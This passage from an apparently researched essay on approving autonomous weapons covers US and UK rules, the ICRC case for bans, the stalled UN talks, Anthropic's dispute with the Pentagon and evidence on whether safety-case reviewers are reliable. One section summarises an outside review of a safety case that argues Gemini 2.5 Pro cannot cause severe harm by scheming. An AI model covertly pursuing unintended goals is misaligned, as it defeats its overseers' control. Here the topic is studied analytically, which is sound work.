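The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own rules on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill. Liang explains that the rules would write the existing review process into law, so that a defence secretary could not drop it by rewriting a directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also need a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its operational test office would have to ensure that each weapon works against an adaptive enemy, although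 the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Most of the text follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Under the bill, each approval would last three years, after which the weapon would need a new review. This improves on the directive, which has no fixed expiry date. But three years is a long time in a war where both sides change their tactics every few months, so the bill depends heavily on the monitoring it requires between reviews.

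The bill is weaker than the directive in other ways. It would put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of both reviews, with a duty to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs only for the review before fielding. The directive requires three officials to agree at each review. Under the bill, a "substantially similar" variant of an approved weapon would count as approved. Read literally, the bill would also free exempt defensive weapons from its testing rules as well as from review, while the directive requires testing of weapons whether or not they are exempt from review.

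One of its exceptions covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary could allow such a weapon after finding it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This comparison resembles the argument from Waymo's crash record, but a new weapon will rarely have a comparable record from combat.

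The House committee's version only told the Pentagon to update its own policy, taking many of the same issues into account. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on 8 December. The agreed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is not yet law. It has sections on an alternative testing pathway for some weapons programmes and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats.

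### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star commander. He thinks success in Ukraine came from a system built to adapt quickly, not from any one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He therefore wants operators, engineers and companies to work together in short cycles, with more decisions and money close to front-line units.

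This could make approval better informed. People who see a drone fail could describe the failure to its engineers the next day, which is faster than any reporting system in the UN vehicle rules. It could also give the same people too many roles. PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate bill describes a version of the command whose commander would be the main operational test authority for robotic systems, so an officer whose job is to field drones quickly would also judge whether they were ready.

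The command's powers are not settled. For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo that told staff to confer with Congress by the end of December on the authority to buy equipment. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. Directive 3000.09 applies to combatant commands, so the new command would still need senior review for a drone that picks its own targets, unless the rewrite of the directive changes that.

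### Safety cases in British defence

Britain has no close equivalent of the American senior review and relies more on written arguments. Since 2004, Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety standard for contractors, has set goals and left the methods largely to the contractor. Its 2007 edition required a structured argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a stated use and setting. Contractors must also show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, that is, until the burden of reducing them further would far outweigh the benefit.

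After the review of the Nimrod crash, the ministry also made named officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life. A duty holder can refuse to operate an aircraft whose safety case is unconvincing. This is a stronger form of command judgement than a general duty of care, because everyone knows in advance whose decision it is.

The ministry added rules for AI in November 2024 with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They cover AI from the first plans to retirement, including learned components inside larger systems and office software. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones upwards. Britain's stated policy also requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as open to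 interpretation as the American one.

A safety case would be especially useful when an enemy adapts. Suppose the case for the launcher-hunting drone includes the claim that it can tell launchers from civilian lorries, given the camouflage the enemy used in spring. In July the enemy begins to hide launchers under lorry covers. Reviewers can see at once which claims depended on the old camouflage and which tests the engineers must repeat. The claims about the drone's engine and radio link still stand. Without the written argument, reviewers would struggle to tell which tests to repeat, and might repeat all of them or none.

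British safety cases deal mainly with accidental harm, so a weapon that never hits the wrong target could have an excellent safety case even if it seldom hits the right one. The American directive requires testers to assess effectiveness and unintended harm together, which suits weapons approval because people also die when a weapon is ineffective.

### Certifying the operator's understanding

The American and British rules both require trained operators, but they mostly treat training as a separate task that follows the engineering. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), several of whom worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, argue that training belongs inside verification and validation. They reason that if nobody can test every state of a system, its users need to understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

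They propose two methods. The first is transparency, meaning information that gives the designer, tester and user the same picture of the system. The user should know the system's goals, how it is meant to treat people, what information it has about its surroundings, the limits of its abilities, how it reaches decisions, and how it divides work with its human partners. The second is training in a wide range of scenarios, in which users watch the system act and check whether it follows the principles its designers built in.

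Auto GCAS gives a simple example of transparency. As an F-16 gets close to an automatic pull-up, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other, so the pilot can see the pull-up coming. A pilot who has watched the arrowheads on many low flights has a fair idea of when the system will act.

A tester could measure this kind of understanding by asking operators to write down, before each of 50 new scenarios, what they expect the launcher-hunting drone to do. If the operators are right in 48 scenarios, a commander can plan missions that use the drone. With only 30 correct predictions, the drone may be no more likely to fail, but nobody can tell when to keep it on the ground. A score of 30 would be a good reason to withhold approval, even if the drone had met every technical requirement.

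The proposal's weakness is that operators learn from the scenarios they see. After correctly predicting the drone's behaviour fifty times in dry weather, they could feel more confident about what it does in fog without knowing any more about it. A clear display can also make a wrong decision look convincing. Operator understanding therefore can't replace evidence about the machine. But it does address the part of the approval that engineers can't supply, because the directive relies on commanders' judgement, and commanders can do little more than guess if they can't predict how the machine will behave.

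### How fast to field

The best argument for faster fielding is that slow evidence goes out of date. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Excalibur isn't an autonomous weapon, but a drone's sensors can be jammed too. If an enemy adapts every six weeks, it will have changed its countermeasures about eight times by the end of a year-long review, and the results will no longer describe current conditions.

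Delay does harm in quieter times too. Engineers showed in flight tests in the late 1990s that Auto GCAS could save an F-16 without bothering its pilot, but the Air Force began to use it only in 2014. Judging by its rescues since then, several people probably died because of the wait, though money and pilots' doubts contributed as much to the delay as certification did. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* mentions another argument for speed, that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The case is even simpler for counter-drone weapons, because the drones are already arriving. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force, who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

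Opponents of haste can also make the enemy their main argument. Gallego warns that adversaries may provoke an accident with a hastily fielded weapon, because the United States could lose its bases in a host country after one strike on civilians there. In the example of the base's gun, such an enemy would push the deaths from mistakes above three. Rushed software also fails without enemy interference. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and that a second had run into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

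These failures happened in tests, which is where they should happen, as supporters of speed would point out. That is a reason to test early and often rather than to test less, because if an army buys 10,000 drones before it finds a software fault, all of them will have it.

The two sides differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. Excalibur's record is an argument against delay, but most of that delay comes from repeating a whole review after a small change. Armed forces can shorten it without lowering the standard by keeping a test range running with the enemy's latest jammers and decoys, retesting only the claims that a change affects, and letting an approval expire when the enemy replaces the countermeasures used in the test. An early release on modest evidence seems right for a gun that shoots at drones over an empty perimeter while an operator watches. The case for waiting is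 much stronger for a drone that looks for launchers among civilian lorries, because the people at risk from a mistake have had no say in the decision.

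## The case for refusing approval

Some critics argue that an authority should refuse certain systems for as long as nobody can predict their effects, however useful they might be. For these systems, they reject the assumption behind every approach so far, that enough evidence of the right kind could justify approval. EASA's plan to keep learned components out of the most critical aircraft functions is a mild civil version of this view. The fullest version concerns weapons and comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

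### The Red Cross argument

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way as Directive 3000.09. Once someone activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect a match with a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a type of tank. Landmines fit this definition without any AI, because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets them off.

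The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The people who plan, order or launch an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they can't pass this duty to a machine.
2. To make that judgement, they must be able to foresee the attack's effects and limit them. For example, they must not aim at civilians or at soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
3. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the exact target, time or place. They must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active.
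4. Some weapons make this impossible, because their users can't understand, predict or explain what they will do.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore "tantamount to blind firing", which the law already forbids, and states should ban these weapons by treaty.

The third premise depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ, but chooses the moment of activation because that is the last point at which a person can make the judgement. This seems right, because if the attack began only when the sensors found a target, there might be nobody present to judge it.

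The fourth premise is the hardest to apply, because predictability is a matter of degree. The ICRC asks that users be able to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty" but gives no figure, and Directive 3000.09's standard of "sufficient confidence" is similarly vague. A government could therefore accept the whole argument and still claim that its own drone is predictable enough to approve.

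The ICRC is also unclear about how many learned components would fail. Its legal analysis worries most about weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, but its final recommendations list weapons that incorporate machine learning, without that qualification, as likely examples of unpredictable ones. Its joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General, in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), called machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally unpredictable software". That description is too sweeping, because engineers can measure how often a frozen network mistakes a lorry for a launcher in given conditions. The argument is much stronger against a weapon that keeps learning during its mission, because its test results may no longer apply by the time it fires.

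The ICRC wants a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look much like one about to raise it, and a wounded soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The ICRC doubts that a target profile, because it is general, could cover all the ways people show they have surrendered or can no longer fight.

### An unpredictable machine or an unpredictable place

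A user may be unable to foresee a strike because of the machine, because of its surroundings, or because of both.

| | Surroundings under control | Surroundings open |
|---|---|---|
| **User understands the machine** | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles, far from other traffic | A landmine in a field that farmers cross |
| **User doesn't understand the machine** | A drone swarm with unexpected group behaviour over an empty range | The same swarm over a town |

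The landmine is the clearest example of an unpredictable setting. Its mechanism is well understood, but the soldier who buries it can't know who will step on it. A better trigger would not help much. In 1996 states agreed to require fences, monitoring and time limits for mines. A year later a large majority decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines.

The law has separate rules against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and against indiscriminate attacks. The first rule covers weapons that nobody could use lawfully in the normal or expected conditions, and government lawyers can apply it when they review a new weapon. A commander has to consider the second rule for every attack, even with a weapon that passed its legal review.

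If the launcher-hunting drone's network confuses fuel lorries with launchers, engineers may be able to fix the fault. But suppose the enemy borrows a civilian lorry to carry troops in the morning and returns it to its owner in the afternoon. The lorry looks the same all day, so even with perfect image recognition, the drone couldn't determine when an attack would be lawful. This is why the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

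### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had asked states to conclude binding rules by 2026. Instead, a five-day review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without agreement even to begin negotiating them.

Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposed task shrank. He favours a treaty, but his account of the wording is specific.

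| Time | Task in the draft |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. Løvold reports that the United States also worked to weaken the text. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) names Israel as another opponent of a binding treaty. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding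 instrument on autonomous weapons*). Pakistan told the conference that its credibility depended on this decision.

Drafting will continue until 2028. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the expert group drafting the instrument will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The loss of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter as much as the loss of "negotiate", because the ICRC is asking for both prohibitions and restrictions, and an instrument without them could be little more than guidance.

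Supporters could instead write a treaty elsewhere and let the major military powers stay out, as happened with anti-personnel mines. The ICRC credits the mine ban with a vast fall in casualties but admits that some powers won't give up mines before their potential adversaries do. In March the ICRC (2026) cited two more encouraging precedents, in which states banned weapons before they were widely used: certain exploding bullets in 1868 and, later, blinding lasers. These precedents fit autonomous weapons only loosely, because each ban covered one narrow device that armies could do without. Autonomy is a way of controlling many kinds of weapon, and some autonomous weapons are already in service.

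### A developer that refused

Without a treaty, refusal is up to governments and the companies that supply them. One company, Anthropic, has refused publicly. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its general-purpose AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for military users always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to drop these limits and allow "all lawful uses".

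On 26 February 2026 the company's chief executive declined, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", and that without oversight they could not match the judgement of trained troops. He conceded that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

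Amodei's objection is weaker than the ICRC's claim, because a weapon can be unreliable and still be predictable. If one shell in ten fails to explode, its user can plan for that. Amodei's objection would no longer apply once models made few enough mistakes, but the ICRC would still ask whether the user could tell in which situations the remaining mistakes would occur.

Anthropic's refusal deserves some weight as evidence, because the company knows its models' failures better than outsiders do and it put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk. But the statement gives no error rates, and the company also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its motives were not purely technical. A judgement about a general-purpose language model is also weak evidence about a gun whose software only tracks drones.

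The government's main argument was about who should decide how the military uses the model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in deploying autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but still wanted the model for "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

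Two courts have since reached opposite results, under different procurement laws.

- **California, 27 August.** US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.
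- **Washington, 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for it. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that it probably would.

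Both cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither settles whether Claude could safely control a weapon. The Pentagon's reasoning is more relevant to that question than the rulings are. The memorandum behind the designation warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If hidden biases are a serious danger in military software, switching to a friendlier supplier doesn't remove them. The concession therefore partly supports the ICRC's worry about opaque systems, although the government made it in a dispute about trust.

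The case also shows how little a developer can enforce alone. Anthropic's limits on Claude's use existed only in its contracts. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch the model off, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors.

### Are soldiers more predictable?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that people are unpredictable too. Tired or frightened soldiers shoot the wrong people, and the ICRC concedes that deciding who is a lawful target is complex for humans. If a drone makes fewer mistakes, refusing to approve it seems perverse.

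Put this way, the reply changes the question from whether a commander can foresee an attack to which attacker has the lower average error rate. Suppose soldiers mistake one civilian lorry in 100 for a launcher and drones mistake one in 200, so the drones look twice as good. But suppose all of the drones' mistakes involve one rare type of ribbed canopy, and an aid agency sends 40 lorries with that canopy down the valley. The drones could attack every one, and a commander who knew only the averages would have no warning. Soldiers with their usual error rate would most likely attack none.

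A better version of the reply is that a commander who sends a platoon into a village can't predict each shot either, and the law allows that. The ICRC can answer that every soldier in the platoon also has a legal duty to judge, and can hold fire when a man drops his rifle. With the drone, the last human judgement comes at launch. To answer this, supporters would have to show that a commander can foresee the drone's conduct about as well as the platoon's. Testers could check this by asking officers to predict both.

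### Limits on area, time and target

The most effective reply is that a commander can make an attack foreseeable by limiting its area and duration. Suppose civilian lorries appear in the valley at random, on average one for every 200 square kilometres searched for an hour. A drone that searches 4 square kilometres for 30 minutes has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting one. If the same drone, running the same software, searches 100 square kilometres for 12 hours, it will meet six on average and almost certainly at least one.

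The ICRC largely agrees. For weapons it would not ban, it proposes limits on targets, area, duration and the number of strikes. It would allow their use only where no civilians are present, with a human supervisor who can step in wherever feasible. It notes that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way.

Limits might also justify approving a weapon that nobody understands. A simple, verified monitor could keep an opaque drone inside a valley without civilians, just as run-time assurance keeps an aircraft above the ground. The user could then limit the drone's effects without being able to explain its choices, so a ban on every opaque design seems broader than the ICRC's second premise requires. But the enemy might defeat the monitor by jamming the drone's navigation, and the valley may still contain wounded or surrendering soldiers. The argument for relying on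 limits therefore works best for weapons that attack unmistakably military objects inside a boundary that survives jamming, and does little to justify weapons that target people.

### What refusal costs

Refusal can also lead to deaths, as in the example of the base's gun, where keeping the old gun for six more months led to two more deaths. The lawyer Joel Thayer raises a different problem in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that armed forces face operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

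The drawbacks of refusing approval don't rebut the claim that existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons, because that prohibition has no exception for useful ones. They are relevant to whether states should agree to new bans. The ICRC describes weapons treaties as a balance between military usefulness and humanitarian risk, so it can't dismiss those drawbacks at that stage. Thayer's point is about who should set the limits, and a government could accept it fully and then impose the same limits itself.

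The most persuasive examples of a ban's drawbacks mostly involve weapons that the proposed bans would not cover. A supervised gun that shoots at incoming drones attacks objects, and the ICRC would restrict it rather than prohibit it. However, the broad wording might prohibit such a gun if it uses machine learning. Negotiators could avoid many of the drawbacks by banning weapons that change during an attack and requiring evidence of predictability for those that do not.

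Refusal also does not have to be permanent. Anthropic's objection was to "today's technology", and a ban on unpredictable weapons would stop applying to a design once its users could predict its behaviour. The ban on targeting people would be more lasting, because the ICRC also bases it on ethical objections that better test results would not remove.

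## Can reviewers tell a sound safety argument from an unsound one?

A safety case protects the public only if reviewers are less likely to approve dangerous systems than safe ones. Suppose 100 developers submit safety cases, and ten of their systems are dangerous. If reviewers accept 95 per cent of the cases for safe systems but only half of those for dangerous ones, they approve about 86 safe systems and five dangerous ones. Dangerous systems then make up about 5.5 per cent of those approved, compared with 10 per cent of those submitted. If reviewers accept 95 per cent of both, the share stays at 10 per cent.

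No published study seems to have measured these acceptance rates for real reviewers, so the debate has leaned heavily on one disaster.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a duct at about 400 degrees. The crew couldn't get to that part of the fuselage, which had no automatic fire suppression.

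Three years later, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which traced the danger to three design changes. Hawker Siddeley fitted the hot duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The danger then lay dormant for years. In November 2004 a hot duct burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

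By then the aircraft's safety case was nearly finished. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire risk from the hot duct, Hazard H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the company's reports. The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable". Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very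 few people there knew the safety case existed.

According to Haddon-Cave, almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that doing the same work with proper care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Nimrod is weaker evidence about reviewers' judgement than critics of safety cases sometimes suggest, because nobody examined a clever argument and was misled by it. A reviewer who opened BAE Systems' reports would have found a fire hazard with no rating beside it. Nimrod does show that three large organisations can produce, pay for and approve a safety case without anyone testing the argument.

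In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them at great length, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and argued that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha report had done much to spread the use of safety cases, heard similar complaints at his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector told him that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

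Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and have its own staff write them with the people who fly and repair the aircraft.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson thinks the trouble starts with what engineers are asked to write. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she sees. People with this bias look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and read doubtful evidence as supporting it too. An engineer whose job is to argue that the parcel van stops for pedestrians will collect tests in which it stopped, and may dismiss a near miss as a sensor glitch. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*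 (2015), Chris Hobbs reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

Leveson prefers a process that the regulator sets in advance. In *NYTimes* (2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that confirmation bias can't affect such a process, because the developer follows it and doesn't choose what to show the regulator.

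This is partly right. A developer working to DO-178C can't quietly leave out an awkward objective. But people still have to decide which hazards to list and whether an odd test result matters, and they can make both decisions with a favourable answer in mind. Her alternative also requires a process that everyone has good reason to trust. Aviation has one for conventional software, but nobody has one yet for a neural network that detects pedestrians, so the van's regulator can't yet choose her alternative.

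Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, singled out this "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Higher accident rates are poor evidence against safety cases, because governments tend to demand safety cases from industries that are already dangerous.

Other engineers on the mailing list disagreed with her from experience. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor reported that the assessors he respected worked the same way under both systems, and that some companies presented the same case for the same equipment to both kinds of authority. Another message there pointed out that a system can be safe even when the argument for it is seriously flawed. Rejecting every flawed argument would therefore keep many safe systems out of service. These accounts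 are anecdotes, though, and people are not good at noticing their own bias.

### Looking for reasons to say no

Supporters of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists and try to counter it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls it a "natural concern" and regards diligent outside reviewers as a good defence, but notes that they usually arrive towards the end. Besides searching for defeaters from the start, the developers might therefore write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. For the van, a counter-case could begin by claiming that it will hit a pedestrian in its first winter. Anyone assigned to support that claim would soon discover that there were no December recordings.

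Few developers publish this kind of work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. It collected only six usable safety arguments, including some from the researchers' own drone projects.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a published safety case for the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that severe harm would require both awareness of its own situation and stealth as good as the best humans', and that the model lacked at least one of these.

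The reviewers admired the clarity of the argument but found serious gaps. The company had not defined "severe harm", and it had limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It gave only a short paragraph to support its premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers offered the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample. No one had to act covertly for a faulty software update to crash 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

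Their second counterexample is less convincing because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Skilled people with enough time can find gaps that matter. But the review took about four person-months, and a safety case for a complete vehicle would be far longer than the one they reviewed. The team also had no sound safety case to review for comparison, so nobody knows how many faults they would have reported in a good one.

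### What two readers found

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) is the earliest systematic study of real safety cases and gives the clearest figures on how much reviewers agree. Two members of the research team separately read three published safety cases and marked every piece of faulty reasoning they found. They then compared notes and kept only the faults that both accepted.

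| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different fallacies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

One fault was the weak support for a claim that flight crew training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements concerned validity, and the others showed only that someone had specified parts of the training. Another fault was the inference that the whole airspace would be safe if each region was safe, which ignores what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the next region. The developer of an autonomous van makes the same mistake if they verify the camera, the planner and the brakes but forget the delay between them.

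The two reviewers' findings overlapped surprisingly little. In the first case this was partly because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring fault, while reviewer B marked it every time. But each also found two ambiguous passages that the other did not.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both readers missed. In the third case, B found eight fallacies, including four of the ten that A found, or 40 per cent. If B found 40 per cent of all the fallacies, there were about 20, and the two readers together missed about six. This estimate assumes that they searched independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to spot. Some are easier than others, and both readers tend to find those, so they probably missed more than six.

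Two of the three documents were preliminary studies, the reviewers were not experts in the subject matter, and they judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe. They found almost no flaws in the Swiss case, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that careful authors can write an argument that withstands hostile review. Greenwell and colleagues planned a controlled trial with students and professional engineers to test whether their list of 33 fallacies helps people judge arguments more accurately.

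To calibrate a method for scoring arguments, Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students rate their confidence in conclusions on a five-point scale. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reports that when the students later rated the same conclusion from the same premises, their ratings typically differed from their first ones by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. If a regulator required the second-highest rating for approval, many borderline cases would pass on one day and fail on another. Professional assessors may well be more consistent, but the experiment did not include any.

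### Putting a number on confidence

A score could make these judgements more consistent, and it could also reveal how quickly small doubts add up. Suppose the van's safety case rests on ten claims, and the developer is 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of ten independent claims, they should be only about 60 per cent confident that all ten are true. A reviewer who has just read ten strong claims is unlikely to feel that much doubt. To be 95 per cent confident in all ten, the developer would need about 99.5 per cent confidence in each.

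But the claims in a safety case are rarely independent. Many may rest on the same recordings, the same simulator or the same team's list of hazards. The answer then depends on how doubts about one claim relate to doubts about the others.

| How the ten claims are connected | Confidence that all ten are true |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 60 per cent |
| They all stand or fall together | 95 per cent |
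| At most one of them can be false | 50 per cent |
| Each 95 per cent figure takes it for granted that the recordings represent the real streets, and the developer is only 80 per cent sure of that | 48 per cent |

The last row multiplies 60 per cent by 80 per cent, assuming that at least one claim would fail if the recordings were unrepresentative. This row is the most worrying because it is probably the most realistic. Each engineer works out a figure for one claim and leaves the recordings to someone else, so the calculation omits doubt about the recordings, which affects every claim.

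Shared assumptions also weaken claims supported by more than one source, just as shared faults weaken a pair of sensors. If the developer did both the recordings and the track tests in summer, the second source adds much less confidence than the reviewer thinks.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to combine such figures. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them, described in 15 papers. They reproduced each method's published example where they could, then altered it slightly to see whether the result remained sensible. For nine methods, they found a case where it did not. Two of the other three had no worked example, and the third's example wasn't suited to a fair test.

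One of Graydon and Holloway's tests involves a system with 21 hazards and good evidence that its developer has dealt with each. Under the method, the top claim scored 0.80 out of 1. When they made the evidence about one hazard thoroughly bad, the score fell only to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable, because every hazard had equal weight and the good evidence about the other 20 outweighed the bad. They then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the machine or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.08. A developer could therefore raise a low score by splitting hazards into smaller ones.

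Another method's result barely depended on confidence that the hazard list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that confidence from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the resulting confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent. A third method scored the frequency and severity of failures separately, so it could not distinguish a system whose common failures are trivial from one whose common failures are catastrophic, although the second was at least 100,000 times as risky.

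Defenders of scoring could answer that engineers would never use the methods so foolishly, or that a method can be wrong in odd cases and still help on average. Graydon and Holloway accept that the second point could be true but note that nobody had shown it. The strongest support for one method was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after a presentation, that it would lead to more accurate assessments. The survey measured how persuasive the experts found the presentation more than whether the method works.

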